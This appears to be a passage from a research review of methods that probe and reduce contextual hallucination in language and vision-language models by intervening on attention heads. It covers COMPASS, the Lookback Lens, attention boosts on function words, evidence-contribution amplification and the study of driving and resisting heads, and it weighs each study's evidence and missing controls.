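All seven results are improvements. The hallucination rate fell least on XSum, where the classifier is most accurate, so higher classifier accuracy didn't lead to a larger reduction in hallucinations.

Sahay and colleagues don't give the original hallucination rates or the number of responses, so it is hard to tell how reliable the improvements are. With 500 independent responses per condition and a hallucination rate of 40%, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points. The drop in unsupported spans is also inconclusive, because more verbatim copying can lower this figure automatically. A span counts as unsupported only if it has no matching phrase of three to five tokens in the source.

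Sahay and colleagues list guided decoding with the Lookback Lens as a baseline but report no results for it. Instead, they cite the 9.6-point improvement on XSum that Chuang and colleagues measured with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their own XSum result for COMPASS comes from a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so the paper gives no basis for its conclusion that the two methods are competitive.

They also list a control that boosts random heads, again without reporting results. That control matters more for the causal question because it would show whether the choice of heads makes a difference. They acknowledge limitations including sensitivity to the controller's settings, possible trouble with very long inputs, and a lack of tests outside standard benchmarks.

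### When moving attention changes little

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also added a boost to attention scores before the softmax, but for function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation). Earlier work had suggested that these words help models keep track of context. They applied the boost to every head in every layer, at strengths of up to 2.

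At the highest strength, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24%. The models' predictions did not improve as expected:

- GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- Llama-3.2-3B got worse, by up to five percentage points.
- OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points over 40 to 90 tokens, for a net effect close to zero.

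Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't control it. In their view, function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. This explanation fits their finding that adding *new* commas at clause boundaries did help GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, compared with adding random words.

The paper acknowledges several limits. It verified the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the boost may not have worked at longer distances. The Llama results come from two runs each, and all the models were base models with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters.

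They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but in their main comparison, the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved better. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B, and OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

These null results don't contradict COMPASS, because the experiment changed attention to "the" and "of" rather than to evidence, and it didn't measure hallucination. But it shows that a measurable shift in attention can leave a model's output nearly unchanged, so the missing random-head results for COMPASS are a serious gap.

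### Amplifying what the source contributes

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, intervened on attention weights and value vectors together. For the set $E$ of source tokens that contain the relevant evidence, the combined contribution of all heads in a layer is

$$B = \sum_h \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_j^h\, v_j^h\, W^h$$

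where $\alpha_j^h$ is head $h$'s weight on token $j$, $v_j^h$ is the value vector and $W^h$ is the head's output matrix.

The team took hallucinated responses from RAGTruth, cut them off just before the false fact, and had Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B continue. With nothing removed, the models gave the supported fact about 62% of the time. With the evidence's contribution removed, they did so only 8 to 14% of the time. A model is expected to do badly without the evidence, but a separate control shows that the effect is specific to the evidence. Of the facts the models had originally stated correctly, 13 to 46% stayed correct when the evidence's contribution was removed, compared with 96 to 100% when the contribution of other text was removed.

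The more informative test of the third claim is whether *adding* to the contribution can correct an error. The team selected points where the models still did not produce the supported fact as their next token, and added extra copies of the evidence's contribution. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. The table shows the percentage of continuations that then stated the supported fact. Some did so even without the intervention, because a continuation can reach the right fact after a different first token.

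| Added contribution | Evidence | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 1× | 41.2 | 27.5 |
| 4× | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| 16× | 61.2 | 25.0 |

This is the strongest evidence here that too little influence from the source causes some contextual hallucinations. The percentages imply only about 80 cases, but the gap is large and the random vectors gave no benefit. Nearly 40% of the errors remained even at the highest strength, so this cause may not explain all of them.

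The intervention scales the product of attention weights and values, but the lookback ratio reflects only the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that low attention weights caused the hallucination. The intervention also requires knowing in advance which part of the source contains the evidence, so it isn't a ready-made remedy.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, amplify whole heads without needing to locate the evidence. They train a classifier on each head's output to distinguish truthful from hallucinated answers, then amplify the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. They report better contextual accuracy on HaluEval and fewer hallucinated objects in image descriptions. This method, too, changes the heads' outputs and not their attention weights.

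Relying more on the supplied text can also cause errors. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several ways of steering hidden states to make models more faithful to a supplied passage. Accuracy improved when the passage contained updated facts that contradicted the model's memory, but it fell significantly for every method when the passage was a distractor. Retrieval systems often supply irrelevant documents alongside useful ones, so making a model rely more on all supplied text could replace one kind of error with another.

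### Heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it

In models that process images, some heads make hallucination more likely and others make it less likely. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture. They ran each model on the misleading question and on a neutral question about the same image, and measured how strongly it favoured the false answer:

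$$L = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

Jiang and colleagues then replaced one head's output in the misleading run with its output from the neutral run. If this lowers $L$, for example from 2.0 to 1.5, the head was pushing the model toward the false answer, and they call it a driving head. If $L$ rises, the head was pushing the model away from the false answer, and they call it a resisting head.

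All five models tested had both driving and resisting heads. The driving effects were spread over many heads and were about 1.5 times as large in total as the resisting effects. The resisting effects were more concentrated, with the top five heads accounting for 27% of their total, compared with 14% for the top five driving heads.

To check these roles during normal generation, Jiang and colleagues switched heads off on 500 new examples. In all five models, switching off driving heads lowered the hallucination rate, switching off resisting heads raised it, and switching off random heads left it nearly unchanged. The table shows the hallucination rate, in percent, before and after switching off driving heads. They identified the heads using only questions about objects, so the other two columns test whether the heads' role carries over beyond such questions.

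| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 |

Resisting heads might correspond to the positive coefficients in the Lookback Lens, and driving heads to the negative ones. The link is plausible for driving heads because the false premise and the image are both part of the prompt, so the original lookback ratio would count attention to either as attention to the context. A driving head that attends closely to the false premise would have a *high* ratio when the model hallucinates, and so a negative coefficient. Boosting its attention to the whole prompt could then make the hallucination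 worse.

Jiang and colleagues classified heads by their effect on the answer rather than by their attention, and they didn't compute lookback ratios. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) comes closer to connecting heads' effects with their attention. In that study, the heads whose removal most affected hallucinated words also gave a larger share of their attention to text relative to the image. This difference between groups of 20 heads doesn't establish that the attention share produces the effect.

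A head's activity can predict hallucination even when the head helps prevent it. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of resisting heads to recognize misleading questions about objects, and it had an AUROC of 89 to 95%. These heads lower the risk of hallucination, but their activity also indicates that the model is in a situation where hallucination is likely. If attention weights behave the same way, a detector could learn to treat strong attention from a resisting head as a warning sign, and a system that suppressed the head for that reason would cause more hallucinations.
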